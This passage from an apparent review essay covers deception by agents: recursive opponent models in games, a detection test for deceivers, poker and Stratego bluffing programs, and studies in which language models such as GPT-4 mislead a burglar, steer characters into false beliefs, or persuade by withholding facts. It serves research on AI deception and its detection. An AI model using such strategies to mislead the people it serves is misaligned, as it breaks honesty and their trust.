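The level-1 buyer's first choice carries less information about her preferences than a naive buyer's. Her reward counts only fruit, distance and price, whereas Strouse and colleagues' Alice hid her goal because her reward included a penalty for revealing it. A model of the observer and a reason to mislead were enough to make the buyer deceive, without a reward for deception itself. Alon and colleagues stress that the observer model alone would not have been enough.

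However, the result depends on careful planning with an exact model of the seller. It does not show that an agent with a rough model, or one that learns by trial and error, would find the same strategy. The red soldiers in Rescue the General had a reason to mislead but did not learn to do so without a bonus.

### Why the target cannot represent the plan

The level-0 receiver in the ultimatum game fails even though it sees every offer and calculates correctly, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses the receiver already has. A sender type missing from its list starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that. Every sender on its list is level −1, so none has a model of the receiver.

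To represent the real sender's plan, the receiver would have to consider a sender who thinks, "If I open high, the receiver will take me for a random sender." Because this thought is about the receiver's own reasoning, a receiver that could consider it would be at level 2. A level-3 sender could then exploit whatever that receiver's model still left out. Alon and colleagues argue that this limit is logical, because an agent that could model every deeper agent would have to contain a complete model of itself.

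The second game shows that the deceiver has the same blind spot one level up. Two players play 12 rounds with one of two payoff tables and learn their scores only at the end. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. A naive row player's choices reveal the table, so a level-0 column player can pick a column where both players score zero. A level-1 row player acts as if the other table were in use. The column player then picks a column where it loses 4 points a round and the row player gains 4. On average, the gap between their rewards is about 7 points a round.

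A level-2 column player recognises the bluff and picks a different column, winning 2 points a round from a bluffing opponent. The row player models the column player as always believing the bluff, so it attributes these choices to random noise and keeps bluffing and losing.

The limit makes one of the paper's definitions too easy to satisfy. Alon and colleagues count a belief as false if the victim considers some other type at least as probable as the deceiver's real one. A level-0 receiver doesn't consider a level-1 sender's real type at all, so its belief would count as false even if the sender made honest offers. The more informative result is that the receiver misjudges the sender's threshold, since it does consider both possible thresholds.

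### Noticing that something is wrong

A receiver can notice deception without understanding it by checking whether the sender it believes in would plausibly make offers like those it has seen. The level-0 receiver never becomes suspicious because a random sender is equally likely to make any particular series of 12 offers. But fewer than one random sender in a million would follow its opening offer with eleven offers of 0.2 or less.

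Alon and colleagues build this check into what they call the ℵ-mechanism, after the Hebrew letter aleph. After every trial, the receiver goes through these steps:

1. For each type it can model, it simulates many games up to the current trial.
2. It checks whether the real sender's offers are typical of that type. The program compresses the series of offers with gzip, a common file compressor, and compares the result with the simulated series. A series that repeats the same offer compresses unusually well.
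3. It checks whether its own total reward is typical of games against that type.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.

The reward check requires that

$$q_{\omega} \le \sum_{i=1}^{t} r^{i} \le q_{1-\omega},$$

where $r^i$ is the reward in trial $i$ and $q_\omega$ is the value below which a share $\omega$ of the simulated totals fall. With $\omega$ at 0.3, the real total must lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles. A second parameter, $\delta$, does the same for the compression check. In the game with payoff tables, where players cannot see their rewards, the test only compares how often the opponent chose each action with how often the modelled type would.

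If no type is left, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and follows a protective policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer. This permanent punishment, called a *grim trigger*, costs both players money. Any sender that wants money will try to avoid it, so the receiver does not need to know what the sender is planning.

The deceptive sender in these experiments knows about the test and can simulate it. It can still pose as a random sender, but only by varying its offers and keeping the receiver's total close to what a random sender would give. This leaves it much less to gain. With $\delta$ at 0.1 and $\omega$ at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender with the lower threshold kept posing as random until the offers this required were no longer worth making, and then triggered the punishment.

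The sender with the higher threshold tried to pass the test only when it was loose. Passing at stricter settings would have required giving away about half the money, and this sender gains nothing from an offer of half or more. Deterring such a sender protects the receiver from exploitation but may also leave the receiver with nothing.

The test can make the split fairer and still leave the receiver worse off. Suppose a deceptive sender gives the receiver 0.3 per trial, or 3.6 over a 12-trial game, and keeps 8.4. If the test forces equal splits for six trials and then ends the game, each player gets 3. The ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's falls from 2.33 to 1, but the receiver gets 0.6 less. In the experiments, the test left the receiver's reward almost unchanged in some settings and cut it by more than half in others.

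False alarms are also costly. With $\omega$ at 0.3, about 60% of genuinely random senders fail the reward check on any given trial simply because of how the check works. The receiver never reconsiders a type it has ruled out, so the chance of wrongly excluding the random sender grows as the game goes on. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two parameters and found that strict ones made the receiver punish random senders, who do not change their offers in response. The best settings against one kind of sender were not the best against another. (The paper is inconsistent about whether raising each parameter makes the test stricter or looser. The percentages here follow its algorithm.)

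A harmless sender can also set off the test. The receiver may have the wrong idea of how such a sender behaves, or the sender may be more generous than any type on the receiver's list, since the reward check has an upper limit too. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive receiver to a paranoid person, who suspects deception without an elaborate theory of what others are thinking.

In the game with payoff tables, the defender gave up much less by protecting itself. When the level-1 row player detected that its opponent's choices were not typical, it switched to the row with the best worst case. An honest player would choose the same row, so the switch meant it stopped bluffing, and the deceiver had no false belief left to exploit. The level-2 column player adapted, and both ended up with zero.

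Alon and colleagues suggest applying a similar test to the output of language models. It would be hard to know what to compare the output with, because an honest language model could give many different answers to the same question, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game needs to simulate only three simple senders.

### How much depth helps

If each level can exploit the one below, an agent might do best to reason as deeply as it can. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested this in four competitive games, beginning with rock-paper-scissors. Their agents' orders of theory of mind correspond roughly to the levels above. A zero-order player remembers that his opponent has mostly played paper, so he plays scissors. A first-order player who has mostly played paper expects his opponent to play scissors, so he plays rock.

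De Weerd and colleagues ran 500 matches of 20 games for each pairing and each combination of learning speeds. First-order players clearly beat zero-order players, and second-order players beat first-order players almost as clearly. Third-order players had only a small advantage over second-order players and sometimes lost to opponents who learned slowly. Fourth-order players had no advantage over third-order players, and the faster learner usually won.

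With only three possible moves, deeper reasoning soon leads back to a prediction that a shallower player could have made. De Weerd and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five moves, and the third-order players' advantage was still small. They found the same overall pattern in a bidding game that requires planning over several rounds. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), they also found diminishing returns above second order among agents who trade. Findings like these led Aitchison and colleagues to stop at second-order predictions in Rescue the General.

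The buyer and seller show the same decline. The buyer gains a lot by moving from naive to deceptive, but the seller's scepticism then removes most of what a deeper buyer could exploit. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefits of depth level off, at least in settings like theirs. Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. An agent that considers three possible models of its opponent at each level has to solve 3 decision problems at level 1 and 27 at level 3.

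*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) simulates the evolution of a population in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception. Investigators had to reason one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produced an arms race towards higher levels. Population size and how agents learned from each other also affected which strategies came to dominate.

These results are compatible, because the value of depth depends on the opponent's depth. De Weerd and colleagues found that, in a fixed match, being several orders above an opponent was about as good as being one above. In an evolving population, opponents' depth can rise, so a level that is enough for one generation may not be enough for a later one. The arms race does not show that the tenth level would be worth as much as the second, especially if reasoning uses up resources. In Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution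 of Deception and Preferences* (2019), agents with greater cognitive ability can sometimes deceive less able opponents, but that ability reduces their fitness. Under some further assumptions, a population can keep an efficient, mutually beneficial outcome only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

Reasoning too deeply can also harm an agent. De Weerd and colleagues' players keep a separate prediction for each order of reasoning they can use and rely on whichever has been accurate, so a second-order player can recognize when an opponent reasons more simply. The agents in Alon and colleagues' interactive POMDPs cannot do this, because they always assume that the other agent is exactly one level below them. A level-2 seller who meets a naive buyer will ignore the buyer's choice of the nearer fruit, even though that choice is honest. If the seller learned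 from one customer to the next, as the recognizer in repeated path planning does, he might discover that his customers reason less deeply than he assumes.

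## Bluffing with and without a model of the opponent

A player who is unsure how an opponent reasons can choose a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against anyone. In poker, such a strategy includes *bluffs*, which are bets on weak hands that may make an opponent with a better hand fold. A player needs only the rules of the game to work out when to make these bluffs. He can also bluff because he has noticed that a particular opponent folds easily. This can earn more, but only if he is right about her.

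Both kinds of bluff appear in *Kuhn poker*, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. The first player can bet a second chip or *check*, which means pass without betting. If he bets, the second player can *call* by matching his chip, in which case the higher card wins, or *fold* and give up the pot. If he checks, she can bet, and then he must call or fold. If neither bets, the higher card wins.

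### Betting on the worst card

Suppose the first player holds the Jack, which both other cards beat. If he checks and folds to any bet, he loses one chip whatever his opponent does, so checking is worth −1.

If he bets, she is equally likely to hold the King or the Queen. With the King she calls, and he loses 2. With the Queen she cannot tell whether he has the Jack or the King. Let $c$ be the probability that she calls with the Queen. He then loses 2 with probability $c$ and wins 1 with probability $1-c$, so betting is worth

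$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-2c + (1-c)\right] = -0.5 - 1.5c.$$

This equals −1 when $c$ is one third. If she calls less often than that, he should bluff with every Jack, and if she calls more often, he should never bluff.

The same reasoning determines how often he should bluff. When she holds the Queen and he bets, she loses 1 if she folds. If she calls, she wins 2 when he has the Jack and loses 2 when he has the King. The two choices are equally good if he has the Jack one time in four, since $\tfrac14 \times 2 - \tfrac34 \times 2 = -1$. He can make them equal by betting every King and a third of his Jacks.

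These frequencies, together with similar rules for the other situations, form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The first player has other equilibrium strategies, including one in which he never makes the opening bet. The second player has only one, which requires her to bluff a third of the time when she holds a Jack and he checks.

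At equilibrium, his bluff gains nothing in the hand where he makes it, because betting and checking with the Jack are both worth −1. Bluffing helps him in the hands where he has the King. If he never bluffed, she would fold the Queen to every bet, and betting with the King would win only 1 from her. When she calls with the Queen a third of the time, that bet wins 4/3 on average.

An equilibrium bluff can be deceptive. Before he bets, she thinks he is equally likely to have the Jack or the King. Afterwards, she gives the Jack a probability of one quarter and the King three quarters. If he has the Jack, she now thinks the false possibility is three times as likely as the true one, which is simulation by Masters and Sardina's measure. She has made no mistake, because she knows his strategy exactly and a quarter of the bets he makes against her Queen are bluffs. An observer who knows an agent's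 policy completely can therefore be right on average and still be misled in a particular hand.

The equilibrium calculation contains an observer model in the broad sense, because it assumes an opponent who knows the strategy and responds as well as possible. But the model does not represent any particular opponent, and nothing the real opponent does will change it.

### Adding a guess about the opponent

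Now suppose the first player has watched his opponent and estimates that she calls with the Queen only 10% of the time. With $c$ at 0.1, a bluff is worth −0.65, which is 0.35 better than checking, so he should bluff whenever he holds the Jack. This is an *exploitative* bluff, because its extra profit comes from a weakness in her play.

The equilibrium strategy earns nothing from this weakness. A player who bets every King and a third of his Jacks does gain 0.35 on each bluff, or about 0.12 per Jack. But she also folds more often when he has the King, which costs him about 0.12 per King. The two amounts cancel exactly. (An equilibrium player does profit from outright blunders, such as calling with the Jack.)

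If the model predicts 0.1 and the true rate is 0.6, the bluff is worth −1.4, which is 0.4 worse than checking. If these were the only two possibilities, the bluff would be worthwhile only if he were more than 53% sure of his model.

He might be wrong because he has seen too few hands. If he bluffs with every Jack, she will hold the Queen half the time, so he sees how she plays it in one of every six hands in which he acts first. Sixty such hands give him about ten observations. If her true calling rate were one third, she would call at most once in those ten about 10% of the time, so he could easily mistake an equilibrium player for a timid one. At a true rate of 0.6, the chance is only about 0.2%. If he is that far off, she has more likely changed how she plays.

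A player who bets every Jack and every King is equally likely to have either, so an opponent with the Queen breaks even on average by calling and loses one chip by folding. Once she notices his pattern, she should start calling every time, and he then loses one more chip with each bluff than he would by checking.

Because he builds a model of her, she can deceive him, and she may also have created the false impression on purpose. As long as he plays the equilibrium strategy, calling and folding with the Queen have the same average payoff for her, so she can fold until he begins to bluff too much and then start calling.

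Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe a compromise in which a player starts with the equilibrium strategy and gradually shifts towards exploiting the opponent's observed weaknesses. They warn that, except in certain restricted ways, this makes the player exploitable too, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment.

### Learning how an opponent plays

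Any program that tries to exploit people must learn quickly. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), who studied the problem in Kuhn poker in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, note that games against humans last a few hundred hands at most.

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, which they first presented in 2005, treat the opponent's whole strategy as something to infer. Their program starts with a prior probability for each possible strategy $\beta$ and updates it after every hand $H$ in the set of observed hands $O$:

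$$P(\beta \mid O) \propto P(\beta) \prod_{H \in O} P(H \mid \beta).$$

If the players reveal their cards at the end of a hand, the program uses the probability that strategy $\beta$ would have played those cards that way. If someone folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the program adds up the probabilities for all the cards she might have held.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be timid, with $c = 0.1$, or stubborn, with $c = 0.6$. The first player bluffs with the Jack and the opponent folds, so she must have had the Queen. The probability that she is timid rises from 0.5 to $0.9/(0.9+0.4)$, or 0.69. After three such folds, the probability is 0.92.

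Southey and colleagues tried three ways of acting on these probabilities:

- The *Bayesian best response* maximises expected winnings over all the strategies the opponent may be using, weighted by their probabilities. At 0.69, a bluff gains about 0.12 on average, so this player bluffs.
- The *max a posteriori* response assumes that the most probable strategy is the true one. This player also bluffs.
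- *Thompson's response* picks a strategy at random according to the probabilities and plays the best response to it. This player would bluff 69% of the time, and so would go on testing both possibilities.

Southey and colleagues tested all three Bayesian players in Leduc hold'em, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and tested Thompson's response in two-player Texas hold'em. Each match lasted 200 hands. In Leduc, the Bayesian players won more than an equilibrium player did when the opponents were drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian players used. Two of the three reached a steady winning rate within about ten hands. They point out that this is the most favourable test, because the players start with a correct prior over their opponents. In Texas hold'em, Thompson's response did about as well as an existing program that estimated the opponent's behaviour from simple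 frequencies.

The results against an equilibrium opponent are less encouraging. In Leduc, a learner can at best break even on average against such an opponent. The Bayesian programs used 1,000 strategies sampled from the prior, and in fewer than 20 hands they assigned almost all the probability to one of them. The equilibrium strategy was probably not in the sample, so the strategy they settled on was the wrong model. Like the receiver in the ultimatum game, the programs could only choose among the hypotheses they already had.

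After a few unlucky hands, the frequency-based program could also conclude that its opponent always had a winning hand, and begin to fold. Once it folded, it no longer saw the cards that would have corrected its mistake. A wrong opponent model can therefore last indefinitely if acting on it prevents the player from testing it.

All of these methods assume that the opponent plays the same way throughout. Southey and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they put off modelling and deceiving opponents who learn because it is difficult even in very small games. Their Texas hold'em model partly addresses this problem. Five parameters describe how the opponent plays, including how often she bluffs compared with the equilibrium rate, and five more describe how she thinks the program plays. Together they give the program a rough second-order model, although this model assumes that her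 view of the program never changes.

### Programs that bluff against everyone alike

The best-known programs for games with hidden information do not model their opponents. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, it calculated what other choices would have earned and made the better ones more likely.

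During a real game, Pluribus improves this learned strategy by searching ahead. It tracks how likely each hand it might hold would seem to an opponent who knew its strategy and had seen the play so far. It then chooses an action for each of those hands, balancing the choices so that its bets reveal little, and takes the action for the hand it actually holds. Brown explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that if the program bet only on good hands, its opponents would know to fold. For the same reason, a player in Kuhn poker needs to bluff with some of his Jacks if his bets with the King are to be called.

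The search does assume that each of the other players may continue with any of four strategies: the one Pluribus learned, or a version of it that is more inclined to fold, call or raise. But Pluribus doesn't know who its opponents are and uses the same approach against all of them. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won 48 big blinds (a compulsory stake) per thousand hands after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. The professionals kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study each other's habits and Pluribus's, but Pluribus could not study theirs. Its success is an empirical result, because the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy does not extend to games with more than two players.

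### Bluffs in Stratego

Stratego hides far more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's Flag. The opponent can see where the pieces are but learns what each one is only when it fights.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) introduced DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. DeepNash plays without searching ahead or explicitly estimating the opponent's hidden pieces. It also learned by playing itself. In each stage of training, a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Once the policy settles, it becomes the reference for the next stage. In simple two-player games, this process provably approaches a Nash equilibrium.

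In one game, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an opponent's 8, as a player would with the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, a weak piece that is valuable because it can capture the 10, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer would naturally interpret the play that way. They inferred the opponents' beliefs from the opponents' moves, without asking them.

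DeepNash may still contain an implicit observer model. Its network takes as input which of its own pieces have moved and which have been revealed in a fight, so its policy can depend on what an opponent could know. A direct test would be to reveal the Scout and see whether DeepNash still used it to chase the 8. If it stopped, that would be evidence that the policy distinguishes between known and unknown pieces, but not that it represents what an opponent thinks.

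*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which adds a search and a separate *belief network*. This network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the information available to Ataraxos. It does not predict what the opponent believes about Ataraxos, though its name could suggest otherwise. The network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, in which the training program had access to the identity of every piece. Its predictions therefore rely on the assumption that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would.

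Before each move in its main test, Ataraxos used the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It then simulated 1,000 continuations, each up to 40 moves long, with its own policy playing both sides. The average results approximate how well each move would do against a copy of Ataraxos, regardless of who the actual opponent is.

Sokota and colleagues measured what each part contributes using Elo ratings, where a higher number means stronger play.

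| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search, with hidden pieces predicted as if the opponent played at random | 2148 |
| Search, with the learned belief network | 2218 |
| The same, without the penalty for departing from the trained policy | 1733 |

The learned beliefs seem to account for a little over half of the improvement from searching, though the ratings of the two search versions have slightly overlapping confidence intervals. In the last row, which removes the penalty, the search picks moves that exploit the peculiarities of its own policy but fail against anyone else, and Ataraxos plays much worse than with no search at all. Ataraxos can therefore make the same mistake as a poker player who trusts a bad model of an opponent, even though it has no model of any particular opponent.

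Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers told him it would not adapt to his play, and the games took place over three weeks, so he had time to look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked online games, but Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents were far below the level of the best players and did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. The test against Niemeijer is therefore much better evidence that a fixed way of bluffing can be hard to exploit, although 20 games against one person cannot rule out a weakness he did not find.

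Players reported that Ataraxos moves its pieces in ways that make the pieces hard to identify. They also said that it uses certain bluffs less often than people do, and uses others that people consider too risky. These are impressions, not measurements, but they fit a program that learned when to bluff by playing against itself, without training on human games.

The systems differ in what they model:

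| System | Model of the particular opponent | Treatment of hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Southey and colleagues' Bayesian players | Yes, updated after every hand | Infer hidden cards and strategy together |
| Pluribus | No | Balances its play over every hand it could hold, and assumes opponents use variants of its own strategy |
| DeepNash | No | Acts on public information and recent moves, without explicit beliefs about hidden pieces |
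| Ataraxos | No | Predicts hidden pieces as if the opponent played like Ataraxos |

The last three programs learned to bluff because bluffing helped them win, and none of them received a reward for causing false beliefs. The red soldiers in Rescue the General did not learn to mislead from the game's reward alone, perhaps partly because they trained for only 300 million interactions, whereas Ataraxos trained for 208 billion moves. Pluribus also had the advantage of calculating what each alternative action would have earned, so it did not have to discover the value of a bluff from the overall result.

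### Language models that keep notes on each other

Language models can bluff without training in self-play, since their training data probably includes a great deal of writing about poker. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tested whether they also develop models of their opponents as they play. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played Texas hold'em for 100 hands per session. In half of the 20 sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file between hands. In the other half, their instructions forbade them to create or open any files. The agents received advice on poker strategy in five of the ten sessions in each half.

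The paper distinguishes simple bluffs, in which an agent raises with a weak hand regardless of the opponent, from bluffs that an agent makes because its model of the opponent predicts a fold. In one example of the second kind, an agent noted that a player named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the third of four betting rounds. It later raised with a weak hand in three successive rounds until he folded. For each kind, the table gives the percentage of hands that contained at least one such bluff.

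| Agents had | Simple bluffs | Bluffs justified by an opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and poker advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Poker advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

The first column supports the claim that agents can bluff without a lasting record of an opponent. Agents with neither notes nor advice bluffed in about a fifth of hands, more often than agents with only notes.

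Lin and Hou conclude from the second column that this kind of strategic deception requires an opponent model, and that agents develop such models only if they have memory. The first claim is true by definition, because a bluff belongs in this category only if the agent has a model that justifies it. The zeros do not establish the second claim, because Lin and Hou assessed the agents' models by reading their notes, and an agent that was not allowed to write notes left them nothing to read. It could still have noticed during a hand that Doyle looked weak and raised for that reason.

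The agents also had different instructions, as those with memory were invited to write things down and the others were forbidden to. Lin and Hou acknowledge this and propose adding a group that would be asked to reflect on their opponents but couldn't keep the result. They also describe the opponent models as unprompted, although they report that the agents without poker advice were told to "track opponents".

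The models were also not very accurate. Agents gave their opponents 56 labels, such as "aggressive", and 31 of these (55.4%) were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others. Guessing would get about 28 right. The agents did tend to use stronger language about players whose behaviour was more unusual ($r = 0.36$), so the notes contain some information. But a bluffer needs to know the direction. In Kuhn poker, knowing that an opponent's calling rate is far from one third does not help without knowing whether it is 0.1 or 0.6. In that example, a player whose model was right 55.4% of the time would gain less than 0.02 chips per bluff.

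Language models also did the coding. Claude Sonnet, the same model that played the games, rated how sophisticated the notes were. OpenAI's GPT-4o re-rated 127 of the 2,950 sets of notes and largely agreed (a weighted kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A program that only looked for certain words and phrases agreed much less, at 0.44. Two language models may read the same meaning into a vague note, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement with human readers would be. The paper reports these checks only for the ratings of the notes, not for the classification of bluffs.

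The agents' actions are the best evidence that memory affected their play. In the opening round of betting, agents with notes and advice followed a standard cautious strategy in 67% of decisions, compared with 79% for agents with advice only. Agents in all five sessions with notes followed it less often than agents in any of the five without. Lin and Hou interpret the difference as deliberate exploitation of opponents, but incorrect notes could also have caused it. The results cannot show whether the notes helped anyone win, because all three agents at a table had the same access to notes and advice, and whatever one won, the others lost. Testing this would require seating agents with notes against agents without them.

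Researchers could also test whether a note causes a bluff by editing it between hands, since the notes are plain text. If changing "folds to aggression" to "never folds" made an agent stop bluffing against Doyle, the note would be guiding its play. If the bluffs continued, the agent would probably be bluffing regardless of its opponent, as the agents without notes did.

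## Language models that reason about whom they mislead

Language models that correctly answer questions about people's beliefs also tend to do well on deception tasks. The first ability might make the second possible, or both might improve as models grow and train on more text. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change what a model knows or infers about its observer and test whether this makes it better at misleading them. Most experiments have only measured the two abilities without making such a change.

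### Lying to a burglar

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) compared the ability to understand false beliefs with the ability to deceive in ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one false-belief task, a visitor asks you which room contains an expensive item, you point out the wrong room, and the model must predict where the visitor will look. Another uses two boxes and a misleading label. The deception tasks have the same rooms and boxes, but the visitor is now a burglar, the prompt includes your goal of preventing the theft, and the model chooses which room to point out or which box to label.

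In the second-order versions, the burglar has learned that you plan to trick him. He will avoid the room you point out, so you can protect the item only by telling him where it really is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the belief tasks and of successful deceptive choices on the deception tasks.

| Task | ChatGPT, rooms | ChatGPT, boxes | GPT-4, rooms | GPT-4, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
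| First-order belief | 98.8 | 83.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| First-order deception | 89.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Second-order belief | 85.8 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Second-order deception | 5.8 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 62.1 |

Older models mostly performed at about chance, with GPT-2 XL choosing the deceptive option 49.6% of the time. Across the ten models, first-order belief scores correlated with first-order deception scores at 0.61 for rooms and 0.67 for boxes. Hagendorff warns against relying on correlations from so few models, and the 0.61 correlation would not be statistically significant. The models also differed in size and training, so the newer ones would probably have done better on almost any reading task.

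The last two rows are more informative because they compare a model with itself. GPT-4 nearly always predicted correctly where a forewarned person would look, but in the rooms task it acted accordingly only 12% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It usually pointed out the wrong room, the one that would have been correct in the simpler task. A model can therefore represent a person's belief correctly when asked about it but fail to use it when choosing what to do.

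Hagendorff then told the models to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge. GPT-4's second-order deception rose to 70% with rooms and 73% with boxes, while ChatGPT stayed below 4% on both. The instruction changed GPT-4's behaviour without changing its size or training, so this result is better evidence that reasoning about beliefs helps a model deceive than the correlation is. But the models also tended to lose track of which item was where, and writing out the steps could have helped with that too.

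He also varied the models' reason to mislead. With no burglar and no stated goal, ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the deceptive option 17% of the time on average. He then added a passage asking the model to imagine that its wealth was at stake and other people were its rivals, and to describe how it might get its way, even unethically. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.4% to 60% in the task with rooms and from 23% to 91% in the one with boxes. The added passage presumably didn't change its ability to represent beliefs.

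Shkolnikov points out that Hagendorff's prompts state what the other person knows and, in the burglar tasks, supply a goal that only deception can achieve. The model has to work out how to deceive the burglar, but it does not have to discover what he believes or find a reason to mislead him.

### Could a shortcut pass the test?

A model might pass a false-belief test by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without representing anyone's belief. It might also have seen the test in training. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the dispute over these explanations. Some researchers wrote new tasks to rule out memorised wording, and GPT-4 still did well, though on one set it scored about ten percentage points below people. Hagendorff also wrote new tasks, but he based them on classic psychology experiments, so a model could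 have recognised the plot even if the wording was new.

Ullman altered a classic task in which someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors came from poor knowledge of the physical world, and that models often corrected them when the prompt explained what a transparent bag implies. This weakens the claim that the models cannot represent beliefs. However, if the prompt says that the person can see the popcorn, a model could also use a shortcut to answer correctly without representing the person's belief.

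A language model can still use a shortcut as its observer model and send the burglar to the wrong room. The shortcut is more likely to fail in unusual situations, such as when the burglar has been warned or the bag is transparent.

### Creating beliefs without speaking

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use actions to give characters chosen beliefs. The model can move people and objects between rooms, hide objects in containers and change their settings. The characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. A typical goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. To achieve this, the model would take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

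Some goals are second-order, such as making one person wrongly believe that another holds a certain belief. Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the goal came about and passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly. The table gives success rates on the false-belief tasks. The question scores come from adding up the paper's task-by-task results.

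| Participant | Produced the beliefs by acting | Answered all the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Humans | 54.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% |

The two oldest models could neither answer the questions nor succeed by acting, which again fits a general improvement over time. But the four newest models had similar question scores and very different results at acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at answering questions but the worst of these four at acting. GPT-5's success at acting on a task was also only weakly related to whether it had answered that task's questions correctly. It succeeded by acting in 73% of the tasks whose questions it failed and in 82% of the others. A score on belief questions is therefore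 a poor guide to how well a recent model can create false beliefs.

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants, who were 40 people recruited online who had passed two practice tasks. The participants dragged figures around a screen, whereas the models worked in text. Slater and colleagues used the visual version for people because they had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. Experts with a strong motive to mislead someone might do much better than these participants.

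People and models both found true beliefs easier to produce than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive signal for alignment. This is little evidence of honesty, because creating a false belief requires keeping a character from seeing something, which makes the task harder even for a model that is willing to deceive. The researchers also note that the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 and that their tasks do not show when a model would choose to pursue such a goal.

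### Finding out what the target believes

Slater and colleagues' characters hold no hidden beliefs, so the model never has to ask them anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set a task in which the model has to ask about hidden beliefs. *Planning theory of mind* is the ability to use an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them.

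In one persuasion game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. Suppose the persuader wants A, while the target at first prefers C, dislikes fast AI development and values public trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, the target will choose B. So the persuader must reveal two of the four facts the target lacks and withhold others.

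Persuaders could not state falsehoods, but winning still involves deception as defined here, because the target comes to believe that A suits it best when in fact B does. Tests of this kind are uncommon. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks relevant to deception by language models. All tested for false statements, but only 18% tested for leaving out relevant truths.

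The target was a program that chose rationally, treated every message as true and truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and preferences. Persuaders could see this information in one condition but had to ask for it in the other. When the information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and human participants won 22%. When it was hidden, the humans won 29%, while the paper's figures for o1-preview range from 10% to 20%. The model did not do significantly better than the 10% that Moore and colleagues used as a generous estimate of chance.

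The experiment varied what the persuader knew about its observer while keeping the model the same. An accurate description of the observer's beliefs and desires greatly increased o1-preview's success, so its messages must have depended on that description. GPT-4o and the Llama models won no more than 20% of games even with the description, so a model also needs enough reasoning ability to use it.

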